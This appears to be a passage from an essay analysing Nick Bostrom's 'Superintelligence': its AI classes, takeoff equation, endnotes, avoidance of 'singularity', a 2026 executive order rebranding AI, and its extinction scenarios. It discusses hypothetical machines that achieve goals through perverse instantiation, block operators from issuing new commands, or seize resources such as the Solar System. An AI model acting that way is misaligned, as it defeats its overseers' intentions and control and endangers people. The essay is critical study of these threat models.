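| Protection against foolish use | limited | limited | possibly some | no entry |

In this comparison, choosing the safest type means choosing between different dangers. People can confine an oracle, though its owner may abuse it, while a sovereign might be safe from abuse but people would have to get it right the first time. Bostrom therefore declines to rank the types and calls for further research (p. 158). The table contains no probabilities, so readers can't use it to weigh a likely misuse against an unlikely escape.

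The gaps in the last column matter because the tool was the proposal that someone was actively advocating. Bostrom lists seven or eight points for each of the other types and four for the tool, three of them about the dangers of powerful search. He doesn't say in the table whether a tool would give its operator great power, though presumably it would.

The four classes overlap, as Bostrom more or less admits. A genie that receives only questions behaves like an oracle. An oracle could write the program for a genie, and even one limited to "yes" and "no" could give the program one binary digit at a time (p. 285). A sovereign whose goal is to do whatever people would have commanded behaves like a genie. He concludes that the real difference lies in which safety precautions apply to each (p. 150). This works for oracles, genies and sovereigns, which he defines by what people can ask of them.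 He defines a tool by how it works inside, so a tool can also belong to another class, and he describes the pocket calculator as both an oracle and a tool (p. 146).

The classes don't cover everything, either. A system that guards one computer network for years has a standing mandate, so it isn't a genie waiting for its next order, but its objectives are much too narrow for a sovereign. Groups of systems also have no class. In a note, Bostrom compares the world economy to an assembly of genies with different masters (p. 285). He can order it to deliver a pizza but not peace, because the economy lacks coordination rather than power.

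Today's AI agents fit the scheme loosely. None of them is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, so the comparison covers only how people use them. A typical agent in December 2026 is a language model running in a loop. It works as a genie, in that it receives a request, makes a plan, runs commands, looks at the results and continues until it can report back. Some agents ask for approval of a plan before they act, which is close to what Bostrom calls a "genie-with-a-preview" (p. 149). The same model is an oracle when someone asks it a question in a chat window, and close to a tool when a company uses it to sort invoices. If the company gives it standing instructions and leaves it running for months, it becomes somewhat more like a sovereign. The type depends on the deployment, which a user can change in a minute.

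This flexibility weakens the case for building an oracle first. An oracle's main appeal is that people can box it, but companies routinely connect their models to the internet because customers want the models to do things.

Today's agents also lack the separate store of values that Bostrom hoped for. He argues that building an agent on purpose may be better than letting one emerge from a tool, since designers could separate its values from its beliefs and have "a known place where we could inspect its final values" (p. 155). Companies did build agents on purpose, but they used neural networks, in which any values are spread through the same billions of numbers as the knowledge.

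### The takeoff formula

In chapter 4 Bostrom asks how fast a machine would go from human level to superintelligence, and writes an equation (p. 65):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness, so it is high when a lot of effort produces little improvement. If optimization power is 10 and recalcitrance is 5, intelligence rises by 2 units per unit of time.

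The effort to improve the system can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world (p. 75). At first, nearly all of it comes from people. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined.

He then works through two cases in a box (pp. 75–77). In the simpler one, recalcitrance stays at a constant value *k*, and the system does all the work, applying all its intelligence to improving itself. Optimization power is then equal to intelligence, *I*, and the equation becomes

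d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*

The solution is *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level. Growth is exponential because the rate of increase is proportional to the current level, as with compound interest. If *k* is 26 months, intelligence doubles every 18 months.

In the other case, people supply a steady amount of effort, *c*, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computer hardware and software combined. Steady effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance keeps falling, in this case as 1/*I*. So growth can be exponential before the machine contributes anything to its own design. Bostrom places the crossover where the system's contribution equals *c*. From there the total effort is *c* + *I*, and

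d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

The time the system needs to reach *n* times its crossover level is 18 × log₂(2*n*/(*n* + 1)) months. The next doubling therefore takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. Under this formula, the system's level becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom says that physical limits would intervene before then, but he oddly writes that "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant" would cease to hold, when in this case he had assumed that it was falling.

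Other assumptions about recalcitrance give very different results. In the next table, the system again supplies all the effort, and growth always starts at the same rate, about 3.9% a month.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 13 months | 26 months |
| Stays constant | 18 months | 15 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 26 months | about 2,200 years |
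| Rises in proportion to *I*² | 39 months | about 1.1 million years |

The machine improves itself in all four rows, but in two of them nothing resembling an explosion occurs. The cases would also be hard to tell apart early on. The first doubling takes three times as long in the bottom row as in the top one, but the thousandfold increase takes about half a million times as long.

The formula clarifies the dispute. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often say that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Bostrom can accept this and still expect a fast takeoff, provided that effort grows quickly enough to compensate. Sceptics therefore have to say how fast the difficulty rises, which is a better question than whether it rises.

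But Bostrom writes that the formula is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms (p. 65). There is no accepted unit of intelligence in which one mind has twice as much as another. An IQ score doesn't solve this, because it gives a person's position relative to other people. Adding *c* and *I* also requires measuring a team of engineers' work and a machine's intelligence in the same unit. The shape of the curve depends on the scale too, so the exponential case becomes a straight line if intelligence is measured by the logarithm of *I*.

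Bostrom says that one could calculate recalcitrance from the effort going into a system and the resulting rate of improvement (p. 66). That would make the equation true by definition, so no observation could contradict it. Electrical resistance is similarly defined as voltage divided by current, whatever the material. Georg Ohm discovered that in metals at a steady temperature this ratio stays the same as the current changes. Bostrom has no comparable discovery about recalcitrance, only arguments about what might make it low.

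In one of those arguments, he thought that a machine that reached human level without having absorbed the contents of the internet could do so within weeks, and would then know far more than any person (p. 71). Developers instead trained language models on much of the internet from the start, while the models were still well below human level, so reaching human level would not bring that particular gain. His argument about hardware has held up better. He expected that when human-level software arrived, there might already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies (p. 73), and companies now run many copies of each model at once.

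Bostrom draws a modest conclusion from the box, that the feedback around the crossover "tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be" (p. 77). He does not need a differential equation to reach it. But the page also has a graph with months along the bottom and a curve that climbs a thousandfold, and a reader may well remember the graph as a forecast.

### Figures, tables, boxes and notes

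The book has 14 figures, 13 tables and 13 boxes. Only three of the figures plot empirical data (on world GDP, experts' opinions and supercomputer speeds), and all three are in the first two chapters. Most of the rest are diagrams of ideas.

A diagram can make a claim look firmer than the argument beside it. On page 70, Bostrom writes that "it is also possible" that people underestimate progress in machines less intelligent than humans, because they see a huge gap between a stupid person and a clever one. The accompanying diagram places the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a line, with a chimp and a mouse further down. In the caption he is more confident, writing that it will "almost certainly" be harder to build a machine as clever as the village idiot than to improve that machine until it surpasses everyone. Bostrom explains in a note that he drew ability as a single dimension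 to keep the picture simple (p. 273).

Bostrom put his 554 notes at the back of the book, on pages 261 to 304. Most references give only an author and a year, so readers also have to turn to the bibliography to find a source. In the preface he recommends the endnotes to readers who want "more of the nitty-gritty" (p. viii), and he adds in a note to that remark, "Not all endnotes contain useful information, however" (p. 261).

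The 21 notes to chapter 10 are a fair sample of how Bostrom uses endnotes. Nine give sources, background or evidence. Five of these belong to the box on strange solutions from blind search, and none is about an actual superintelligence, because none existed. Six add a doubt, an exception or a reply to an objection. In one of them, Bostrom points out that a genie that cannot disobey a new command could still prevent anyone from giving one. Four explain terms, and in one of these he warns readers not to take the names "oracle" and "genie" seriously as analogies.

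The remaining example, about the pizza and the world economy, is a side-issue and a joke. Bostrom remarks that an oracle would need some way of choosing the most informative true answer, and adds that someone who asks about the next election would not want "a comprehensive list of the projected position and momentum vectors of nearby particles" (p. 285). Other side-issues are stranger. After imagining a planet with seven quadrillion inhabitants, he notes that it would implode unless it were hollow or made of very light matter (p. 271). He also describes the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock, and compares it to academics who have received tenure (p. 280).

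Some of the notes contain doubts that would change how one reads the text. On page 151, Bostrom writes that the failures of ordinary software "in no case" amount to an existential threat. In the note he allows a possible exception for software connected to nuclear weapons and recounts two false alarms, an American one in 1979 and a Soviet one in 1983 (p. 286). He ends Chapter 4 by conceding that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded" (p. 77), but he mentions only in the note that there might be no takeoff at all (p. 274). The 18-month doubling in that chapter's box assumes steady effort, but in another note Bostrom concedes that the semiconductor industry put in more and more money and people as chips improved, so hardware alone had not progressed that fast for a given amount of effort. He thinks the figure is more plausible once software is included.

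Endnotes keep the pages clean for general readers, who would probably have found footnotes tiresome. Their main drawback is that anyone who skips them will think Bostrom is more confident than he is.

The notes are also unevenly distributed. Chapter 1, on the history and current state of AI, has 84 notes in 21 pages, or four to a page. Chapter 8, on whether the default outcome is doom, has ten notes in twelve pages. Only the short final chapter is as sparse. This is reasonable, since history has sources to cite and chapter 8 mostly combines conclusions from earlier chapters. Still, the claim that made the book famous has far less documentation than material few readers would dispute.

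### Kurzweil's notes

Plenty of books with hundreds of notes are not academic. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), by an inventor and futurist, predicts that people will merge with their machines and overcome the limits of biology. Its notes run from page 497 to page 602, which is more than one page of notes for every five pages of text, compared with about one for every six in *Superintelligence*. Kurzweil has no separate bibliography, so Bostrom's twenty-page bibliography should be counted with his notes. The difference then disappears, and the two books are about equally scholarly if judged by the bulk of their references.

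Kurzweil also uses most of the other devices. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and the coming changes in technology into three overlapping revolutions. He thanks a reader in the acknowledgements for checking the mathematics. He spends one chapter of more than fifty pages answering fourteen named criticisms, from "The Criticism from Incredulity" to "The Criticism from Holism". The book still does not read like philosophy. Another chapter is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and the opening notes are attached to memories of his parents, the children's books he read at eight and a program he wrote in the 1960s.

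Kurzweil and Bostrom differ more in how they use the devices. Kurzweil's epochs follow one another, ending with "The Universe Wakes Up", while Bostrom's classes are mostly alternatives, and he spends much of his time on how each could fail. Kurzweil states without hedging his basic philosophy that, whatever difficulty people face, "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail" (p. 2). Bostrom calls his equation merely qualitative on the page where he introduces it.

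Heavy annotation makes disagreement harder in either register, because a critic who hasn't worked through the notes can always be accused of missing something. Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, found the claims in Kurzweil's book outrageous, but wrote in a blurb that they were "so footnoted, documented, graphed, argued, and plausible in small detail" that they required an equal response. Kurzweil's website offers the endnotes as a separate download. *Superintelligence* has 554 notes, but a critic of its chapter on doom has only ten to read.

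## Leaving out "singularity" and "transhumanism"

In the first paragraph of chapter 1, Bostrom writes that his book is not about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or the "miscellaneous notions" called the singularity (p. 1). On the next page he explains that he avoids the word because people have used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations" (p. 2). Since most of these meanings and connotations are irrelevant to his argument, he proposes to use more precise terms.

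Bostrom could have dealt with the confusion by defining "singularity". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts that the singularity will happen, defines it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. But a reader who associates the singularity with people hoping to live forever will still do so after reading a definition, so the word's aura was probably the decisive reason for leaving it out.

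Bostrom's own wording in this passage isn't neutral. He uses "millenarian", a term for sects that await a total transformation of the world, and calls readers who find graphs of economic growth persuasive "these folk" (p. 2). Yet he has just presented such a graph. He opens the chapter with the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer society, every 909 years in farming society and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about 144 times faster again. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, which Bostrom gives as "about every two weeks".

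This is standard material in books about the singularity. Bostrom uses it to get the reader's attention and then says that his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises" (p. 3). That is fair, because his later argument about machines that improve themselves does not depend on Hanson's figures.

### Three replacement terms

Accounts of the singularity usually combine three ideas, which *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists as acceleration (technology advancing faster and faster), discontinuity (a sudden break with the past) and superintelligence (minds far beyond the human level). Bostrom sets acceleration aside on page 1 and uses separate terms for the other two.

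"Machine superintelligence" refers only to a level of ability. Someone can use the term without having a view on how quickly machines will reach that level or whether life will be better afterwards. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a fast process in which machines improve machines, but leaves out what happens to people. "Takeoff" suggests that machine intelligence will rise, but doesn't specify the cause or the speed. Bostrom can therefore discuss a slow takeoff, whereas a "slow explosion" would sound absurd.

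Separate terms make some disagreements easier to state. *The Singularity Controversy* describes the position of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who uses one physical quantity, the energy density rate, to trace a single process of evolution through galaxies, living things and aeroplanes. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, so if someone asked him whether he believed in the singularity, he would have to answer yes and no. It is much clearer to say, in Bostrom's terms, that he expects superintelligence but doubts an intelligence explosion.

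"Explosion" is no calmer a word than "singularity", though, and Bostrom's own movement already used it. The statistician I. J. Good introduced "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group co-founded by the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was using the term four years before Bostrom's book. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and mentioned that later authors had called Good's idea "the Singularity".

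The idea of a limit to prediction disappears entirely. In a note, Bostrom quotes a conversational remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue" (p. 261). Many later writers took the singularity to be a point past which nobody can foresee anything. Bostrom could not have used the word in that sense, because much of his book is about what a superintelligence would do, and the index has a subheading for predicting its behaviour (p. 328).

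Mathematicians have a stricter meaning for the word. To them a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by becoming infinite. Walsh gives the example of 1/(1 − *t*), which does so at *t* = 1, and remarks that the technological singularity is nothing of the kind, since exponential growth never reaches infinity. But Bostrom's takeoff formula can produce a true singularity. Suppose that the machine supplies all the effort to improve itself and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The formula then becomes

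d*I*/d*t* = *I*²

With a starting level of 1, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is Walsh's example. The index gives only a few pages for "singularity", and one of them is page 75, where the box on the formula begins and the word has a precise meaning.

### What the index shows

The index to *Superintelligence* gives a rough measure of how far Bostrom kept to his decision.

| Subject | Pages listed in the index |
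|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 136 |
| Seed AI (a simple AI designed to improve itself) | 58 |
| Whole brain emulation | 42 |
| Biological enhancement | 18 |
| Singularity | 6 |
| Transhumanism | no entry |
| Takeoff | no entry |

An index records where a subject comes up, not every appearance of a word. "Takeoff" has no entry even though it is in the first section heading of chapter 4, so a missing entry proves little by itself. Still, the gap between 136 pages and six is large. The six are pages 1, 2, 49, 75, 261 and 274, and the last two are endnotes. None is in the eleven chapters from "Decisive strategic advantage" to "Crunch time", which contain the whole case about power, motives and control.

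Bostrom uses "singularity" five times on pages 1 and 2, three of them in quotation marks, and only in the passages where he sets it aside. In the text he names Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay made the term popular (p. 2), and he returns to Vinge on page 49. Von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, would have made the word more respectable, but Bostrom leaves him to the endnotes. The word also appears in the titles of works he cites, such as Vinge's essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity" (p. 323).

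Bostrom gives no reason for leaving out "transhumanism". He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, but the title page describes him only as the director of his institute and a professor at Oxford. An innocent explanation is that a book about the dangers of machines does not need a position on ageing and death. Many readers would also have judged him by the word before reading his argument.

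The book still covers many of the movement's interests. Genetic selection, brain implants and the simulation of scanned brains take up much of chapter 2, and in chapter 14 Bostrom considers the interest that people alive today have in superintelligence arriving soon, since it might greatly extend their lives (pp. 245–246). On the last page of the main text he hopes for a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" (p. 260), which is at least a little techno-utopian. Some of these subjects have more sober names. In the index, "uploading", the transhumanists' usual word for copying a mind into a computer, redirects to "whole brain emulation". But "brain implant" redirects to "cyborg", so nobody can have edited the index systematically to make the book sound respectable.

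### The people and terms that stayed

Vinge and Kurzweil have three pages each in the index. Yudkowsky has about seventeen, more than any other person, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, is next with fourteen. Six of Yudkowsky's pages (pp. 211–216) cover his proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky also coined "seed AI", as Bostrom acknowledges in a note (p. 266). A reader who has never heard of the Singularity Institute will therefore pick up much of its vocabulary.

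Bostrom is open about these debts. His bibliography lists nine works by Yudkowsky and labels one of them a blog post (p. 324). He also cites an article from the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (p. 323), which began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In the acknowledgements he thanks Yudkowsky and his fellow transhumanist David Pearce. The list is alphabetical and gives no affiliations, so Pearce comes between two academic philosophers, Derek Parfit and Huw Price (p. ix). This is normal in an academic book, but a reader who doesn't know the names can't tell which people are professors and which are transhumanists.

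By then the movement was dropping the same words. The World Transhumanist Association had adopted the name Humanity+ in 2008, and the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. In the notice *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations.

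The institute chose its new name more for reasons of reputation. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". In the notice, the institute responded to the worry that "MIRI" barely described its work by calling this "a feature, not a bug". Both Bostrom and the institute ended up without "singularity", though he wanted more precise words and the institute wanted a vaguer name. A month later MIRI announced a new website that reflected its shift away from "movement-building".

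A commenter on LessWrong, a blog that Yudkowsky had started, gave much the same two reasons as Bostrom. Under the post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, this reader wrote that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". (The commenter also passed on a suggestion that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler.)

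Bostrom's bibliography lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as the publisher of five of Yudkowsky's works (p. 324). Four of them, including *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), date from before the institute took that name. The institute did not ask for this in its notice. Its copies of both papers include a suggested citation that lists the Singularity Institute as the publisher, followed by a line explaining the change of name.

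As a result, someone reading down the bibliography gets the impression that Yudkowsky had been writing for a body with a plain scientific name since 2001. There is no evidence that Bostrom intended this. People who compile bibliographies often update an organisation's name, and in the web version of the 2010 paper the institute itself replaced "The Singularity Institute" with its new name in the sentence about its aims. Even so, the suggested citation was better scholarly practice, because it let readers see who had published the work at the time.

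### Critics who kept the old label

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also at Oxford, did not accept the change of vocabulary. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he divides the debate into two faiths. He calls people who believe in true AI and in Good's "intelligence explosion" the "Church of Singularitarians", and those who don't "AItheists". He thus uses Bostrom's preferred term to help define the group Bostrom wanted to keep away from. Floridi also put "Singularitarians" in the title of an article for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, and in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* he calls such scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible".

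Floridi's church and Bostrom's "unholy" aura are both jokes that use religion as a reproach. Floridi's label fits Bostrom only loosely, since Bostrom sets no date for an intelligence explosion and does not expect it to turn out well by default. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) treats the two as opponents and compares the narrative choices in their work, which is more informative than sorting them into churches.

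The philosopher David Thorstad uses the word "singularity" without mockery in a 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people, and Thorstad counts Bostrom's book among its leading philosophical defences. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places Thorstad among the sceptics who think arguments for the hypothesis rely on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. His objection applies whether the process is called a singularity or an intelligence explosion.

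Writers who take the danger seriously have also kept the word "singularity". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) discusses the intelligence explosion under the heading "Will AGI Lead to a Technological Singularity?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The review lists Bostrom in the same citation as Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky. It also mentions a critic who found Kurzweil's empirical case for the singularity unscientific. Bostrom could agree with that critic without changing his own argument, because he does not rely on Kurzweil's curves, and the shared citation, though convenient, hides this difference.

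### "Superintelligence" since 2014

In 2014 few people outside the field used the word "superintelligence", so Bostrom could largely decide what it meant. Companies have since adopted it as a name. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Bostrom did not coin the word, and it is hard to say how much his book helped it spread.

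Some of the newer users of "superintelligence" have also strengthened its meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Like the takeoff formula, "1000x smarter" requires a unit of intelligence, and nobody has one. Bostrom's definition requires only that a machine greatly outperform people.

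The US government went much further in the other direction. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order also says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

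The order defines the new term by referring to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives set by people. A satnav meets this definition, and so does Deep Fritz, the chess program that Bostrom's definition excludes (p. 22).

For now, the change is mostly in wording. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term and federal law covers the same technologies as before. But the order also requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. Inside the Suits calculated that it was due by 28 November.

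Two meanings this far apart can cause misunderstandings. In the week that Giella published her article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He presumably meant something close to what Bostrom meant, but under the order's definition the ban would include the satnav. Using the word this broadly also makes it harder to tell when superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has arrived. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, the linguist Tony Thorne (2026) reproduces ChatGPT's answer when he asked which term it preferred. The answer included the sensible point that "superintelligence" can make a prediction sound like a description of the present.

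The word "superintelligence" was never perfectly neutral, because "super" is also praise in everyday English. Trump likes the word for that reason, and told reporters, "It's not artificial, it's super," adding that it might sometimes be "too super". By December 2026, both of Bostrom's complaints about "singularity" also applied to "superintelligence". People used it in incompatible senses, and the order used techno-utopian language, promising "limitless opportunities". The definition on page 22 still makes the meaning clear to anyone who reads the book, but it doesn't change what the title suggests to someone who hasn't.

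Not everyone has followed the order. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of several federal departments, even though Trump had called people who kept using the old term "the enemy". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it. That would return the term to roughly Bostrom's meaning.

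## How the book describes extinction and other extreme outcomes

On his website, Bostrom describes existential risks as "ways in which we could screw up badly and permanently". In *Superintelligence* he defines an existential catastrophe as "a terminal and global destruction of humanity's axiological potential" (p. 120), where "axiological" means having to do with value. He adds, more plainly, that such a future would contain little that we have reason to value. The definition means nearly the same thing as the description on his website, but in the book he mostly writes about the end of the world in formal language like this definition's.

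### Names for disasters

In chapter 8, Bostrom calls a project's failure "benign" if people can try again afterwards, as when the money runs out, and "malignant" if it causes an existential catastrophe, terms doctors also use for tumours. He infers from this definition that the number of malignant failures that will ever occur is "either zero or one" (p. 120), because nobody gets another attempt after the first. Such a failure also presupposes a good deal of success, since a weak machine couldn't do enough damage.

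One kind of malignant failure is "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its goal as worded but violates its programmers' intentions. Bostrom sets out his examples in pairs of lines, like entries in a software fault log. The goal "Make us smile" has the perverse instantiation "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles" (p. 120). If the programmers forbid the machine to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they give it a conscience and the goal of avoiding guilt, it removes "the cognitive module that produces guilt feelings" (p. 121).

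The format leaves readers to imagine the faces. They also learn to distrust the next repair, because every repair so far has led to another fault. Bostrom concludes that we should stay worried about a goal even after we have looked hard for a perverse instantiation and found none, since a superintelligence might still find one (p. 122). This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it also means that failing to find a fault in a proposed goal could not, by itself, count as evidence against his view.

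Bostrom uses "infrastructure profusion" to describe a machine turning large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. He calls the resulting loss of everything people might have valued a "side effect" (p. 123). Both terms are abstract and neither mentions people, so a reader can finish the definition without noticing that it describes an outcome in which everyone has died.

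Bostrom's third name, "mind crime", is alarming, unlike the first two, which are unemotional names for outcomes that would alarm readers anyway. A superintelligence might simulate people in such detail that the simulations are conscious, experiment on them to learn about human psychology, and delete them afterwards. He compares this to scientists killing laboratory rats and says the result might be "equivalent to genocide" (p. 126). Few readers would have worried about events inside a computer, and he says he gave this failure its own name partly because it is "easy to overlook" (p. 125).

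All three names make it easier to discuss a whole class of cases without retelling a story each time. They can also make the classes sound better established than they are. Engineers usually learn about failure modes from actual failures, but Bostrom worked out most of these by asking what a hypothetical machine would do.

### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The goals in Bostrom's examples are often trivial. His most famous machine manages a paperclip factory. Its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts "first the Earth and then increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips (p. 123). Bostrom uses such a dull goal to show that the danger comes from how the machine pursues it.

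Bostrom argues that asking for fewer paperclips might not work (pp. 123–125). Suppose the goal is to make at least a million. A reasonable machine would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories. Even if it were 99.9999999% sure, making more paperclips might raise the probability slightly. Since its goal gives no weight to anything else, even that tiny gain would be a reason to continue.

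If the goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, the machine eventually stops making them but keeps counting them, and builds more computers to check for mistakes. Allowing anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000 makes no difference, because the machine still can't be certain that the total is in that range. Bostrom then considers a machine that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success. It doesn't have to find the best plan, but nothing stops it from choosing that plan, and the first one it finds might use the whole galaxy.

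The argument depends on the machine having no reason to stop. Bostrom mentions that its goal could include a penalty for plans with very wide effects (p. 123). If the penalty for each extra factory outweighs the gain in certainty, the machine will stop building them. Its designers must then define "wide effects" in a way that a superintelligence can't get around. Bostrom says that people can believe they have a solution far more easily than they can find one (p. 124), though he doesn't claim that finding one is impossible.

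In another example, the machine's final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The machine turns the Solar System into computers, "including the atoms in the bodies of whomever once cared about the answer" (p. 123). Bostrom mentions human extinction only in this subordinate phrase, and the joke is that nobody is left to read the proof. He credits the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in a note (p. 282).

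On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of advanced superintelligence.

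Bostrom's scenario, in which a machine consumes the Solar System to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, requires a superintelligence that has this as its final goal and enough power that nobody can stop it. Claude met none of these conditions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it worked for months under expert guidance. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore not evidence against Bostrom. The proof doesn't support his scenario either, because he calls a proof harmless and says the danger lies in what a machine might build to get one (p. 123).

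The checking does illustrate his argument about certainty, though. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about such a proof, including whether it relied on a bug in the core of Lean itself. Torres describes the checks that the Lean community ran to answer them before certifying the result. There must still be some minute chance that every checking program shares a fault. The mathematicians had other things to do, but a machine whose only goal was to be certain of the proof would have gone on checking.

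### The arithmetic of the cosmic endowment

In Box 7 (pp. 101–103), Bostrom uses numbers rather than adjectives to convey the stakes of extinction. He tries to measure the "cosmic endowment", meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could eventually use. It is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating, which puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He estimates that self-copying probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light, and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99% of it.

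To estimate how many people with ordinary human bodies could live, he supposes that a tenth of these stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, each planet has room for 10¹⁶ lives. The faster probes would reach 2 × 10¹⁹ such planets, which gives about 10³⁵ lives, while the slower ones would give about 6 × 10³³. Giant rotating space habitats would raise the total to perhaps 10⁴³.

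He then considers minds that run on computers:

| Step | Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|
| Power from one star like the Sun | 10²⁶ watts |
| Computer operations per second with that power | 10⁴⁷ |
| Operations per second from all the stars in reach | 10⁶⁷ |
| Time for which a typical star keeps shining | 10¹⁸ seconds |
| Operations in total | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations needed to simulate a brain for 100 years | 10²⁷ |
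| Lives | 10⁵⁸ |

Bostrom converts watts to operations using a physical limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At about room temperature this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 10²⁶ watts is enough for somewhat under 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. He counts each erasure as one operation, which is probably generous because an ordinary arithmetic operation erases more than one bit, but a total a hundred times smaller would hardly matter here.

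The table omits the important step, which is that Bostrom starts counting digital minds, "as we should" (p. 102). This raises the total by a factor of 10¹⁵ between the space habitats and the computers. Readers who doubt that a simulated brain can be happy, or be anyone at all, have to use the earlier total of 10⁴³. Those who think it is no loss if a possible person never exists can't use any of these totals to measure the loss from extinction. Much later, Bostrom acknowledges that reducing existential risk is our main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective" (p. 260), but he doesn't say in the box that readers need to share that perspective.

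On these figures, the deaths of the eight billion people now alive are a negligible part of what is bad about extinction. Bostrom doesn't point this out. He writes out 10⁵⁸ in full, then illustrates it by saying that if one teardrop of joy stood for the happiness of a whole life, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia" (p. 103). This is an underestimate, since drops of an ordinary size, a twentieth of a millilitre, would do so for more than a hundred times as long. He ends the box by saying that it is "really important" to make sure that these are tears of joy.

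### A question and some jokes

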